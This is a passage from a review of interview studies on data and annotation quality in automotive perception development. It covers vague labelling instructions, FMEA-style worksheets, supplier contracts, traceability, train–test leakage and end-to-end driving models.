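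One team does write data requirements, in documents that set out the quantity and distribution of the data to collect. Variety is harder to check. A participant asked how a team could know that it had covered enough variety of children, not just enough children. The chain breaks here at the verification evidence, because a row can require a count by age, clothing and posture but can't show that those are the right features to count.

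### Vague annotation instructions

According to one Precog participant, hundreds of annotators had interpreted the same specification differently, so they gave one type of object different classes in different images. The participant considered this a bigger problem than bounding boxes that were off by two pixels. Workshop participants also ranked consistency first among the annotation topics, and none voted for pixel precision. Heyn and colleagues therefore advise companies to concentrate on consistency.

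The vote only weakly supports that advice, because consistency received five of the 31 votes (16%) and three other topics received four each. In the earlier KITTI experiment, wrong classes did about as much harm as badly placed boxes, but those wrong classes were random. Annotators who all misread the instructions in the same way could do more harm. A team should test both kinds of error on its own detector before deciding which to pay to correct.

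A later study looked at annotation in more depth through 19 interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research institutes in Europe, held mostly in late 2024 and early 2025. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) classifies the annotation errors, and *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) examines the annotation instructions. The participant lists match, so these papers also count as one body of evidence.

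Many of the complaints concern labelling defects that would fit into a row. The requirements in this table are constructed:

| Complaint | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| A list of classes from the US had no trams | The list shall include every type of road user in the ODD |
| It was unclear whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian | Construction workers on foot shall have the class "pedestrian" |
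| Nobody could tell which version of the annotations had caused which problem | Every batch shall record the version of the guide its annotators used |
| Manual checks fell from 10% of the labels to 5% | Checkers shall inspect a random sample whose size follows from the permitted error rate |

The permitted error rate needs justification. One interviewee said that annotation companies aim for 95% accuracy. In the earlier cyclist example, a 5% error rate in the test labels would lower the acceptable measured miss rate from 8% to about 5.3%.

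### Would practitioners want a failure-mode worksheet?

Saeeda and colleagues sorted the annotation problems into 18 types and asked four experts to assess the list in a questionnaire. A carmaker's safety expert called the list a "failure-mode catalogue" and compared it to FMEA. An expert from a supplier wanted a matrix of severity and probability. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that practitioners would welcome something like a failure-mode worksheet, but it consists of four opinions and does not show that the list helps a team find defects.

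A safety team would also need to revise the list before adopting it. The researchers removed every topic that came up three times or fewer, but an FMEA should keep a rarely mentioned defect if it could kill someone. The team would also have to separate dataset defects, such as wrong classes, from process defects, such as a missing feedback loop, because the list mixes the two.

### Contracts and hand-offs

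Carmakers traditionally write a specification, send it to several suppliers and choose a bid. Precog participants said this does not work for data, because neither side knows at the start which data the model will need. One company had chosen its supplier partly because the two companies could make changes without renegotiating the commercial terms.

A flexible contract makes sense, but it still has to define what counts as an acceptable delivery. A participant told Heyn and colleagues that carmakers were pushing suppliers for clearer quality metrics, which suppliers found hard to devise. A row gives both sides a requirement, an owner and a check to agree on, and they can revise it as they learn more.

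Carmakers can't always see the evidence that would verify a data requirement, because some suppliers treat development details as intellectual property and show them only at occasional on-site reviews. Yet one participant said that a carmaker can't simply believe its supplier and has to find out what data the supplier used. A row can state what evidence the carmaker needs, but the carmaker has a right to see it only if the contract grants one.

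Instructions can also reach annotators incomplete or altered, a university researcher told Saeeda and colleagues. A machine-learning expert at a carmaker said that teams doing their own annotation may pass on details only in meetings, and that people then forget them. An expert at a supplier said annotators report that they could do better work if they knew what the labels were for. They could find this in the effect column of a row. For example, an annotator who knows that a missing box could lead a turning car to miss a cyclist has a good reason to look again at a dark corner of the image.

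### Traceability and leakage

Seven of the 19 Precog participants raised traceability. When a system misses a performance target, they find it hard to tell whether the data, the model or conventional software is the cause. This can break traceability at any point between the hazard and the evidence. A worksheet helps if each row links to a dataset version and a model requirement, but those links become misleading if nobody updates them.

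For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people at one carmaker about leakage between training and evaluation data. Two researchers coded the transcripts together over seven sessions. All six participants who prepared data or built and tested models had encountered leakage, some in academic projects. One had pooled images from several vehicles and split them at random.

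System designers wanted data requirements for coverage and representativeness, while machine-learning engineers wanted rules for splitting data by time and place. A project needs both, since a dataset can cover every condition and data can still leak between the training and test sets. A row for leakage in the safety analysis would help because keeping all recordings of a junction in one set is a clear countermeasure. Babu and colleagues found that prevention depended on experience rather than formal policy. They also suggest that the company contains leakage well, because the cases people reported never reached production, but this evidence excludes leaks that nobody noticed.

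### What changed by 2026

The later studies had different participants and questions, so they can't measure a trend. The range of viewpoints is also narrow, because every study's lead author works in Gothenburg and employees of Volvo Cars or the labelling company Kognic co-wrote several of the papers. None of the research questions concerns ISO/PAS 8800, so its effect on practice remains unknown.

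The earlier complaints persist in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026), which is based on interviews with 16 people, three of them from research institutes, between March and June 2025. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently. Saeeda and Abraham conclude that requirements fall behind as sensors, models and regional safety tests change. The quotations are clearer evidence of the changes than of neglected documents, so this conclusion is partly inference. A row can become outdated in the same way, so a new camera, for example, should trigger a review of every row that depends on camera images.

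For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 people from nine organisations between April and June 2026. Nine of the 16 worked on automotive and safety-critical AI. Some participants worked with end-to-end models, which turn sensor data directly into driving commands. One described a "pixel to torque" problem, in which it is hard to tell whether the images, the training data or the model caused a car's mistake.

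Such a system may have no separate pedestrian detector, and so no miss rate to limit. The chain then lacks its usual model requirement, so a row has to link the dataset defect directly to the car's behaviour. The labels change too, because the model learns from recorded human driving and the team has to judge whether that driving was good. If the recorded drivers often roll through stop signs, the failure mode is "recordings show cars failing to stop", and the team checks for it by counting complete stops.

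Teams have also begun to use models to check labels. One participant's team trains a model, runs it on all the data and re-examines the sequences where its output differs most from the annotations. This can cover far more data than human reviewers could. But a model trained on faulty labels may reproduce their errors, as happened with the missing objects in KITTI, so the team still needs blind re-annotation of a random sample.

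Gopinath and colleagues also found that teams own individual data sources, models or checks, but nobody owns the chain that connects them. A defect can therefore pass through several stages that each look correct. In addition to an owner for every row, a company needs someone, most naturally a safety engineer, who is responsible for the whole worksheet and can stop a release when a link is missing.
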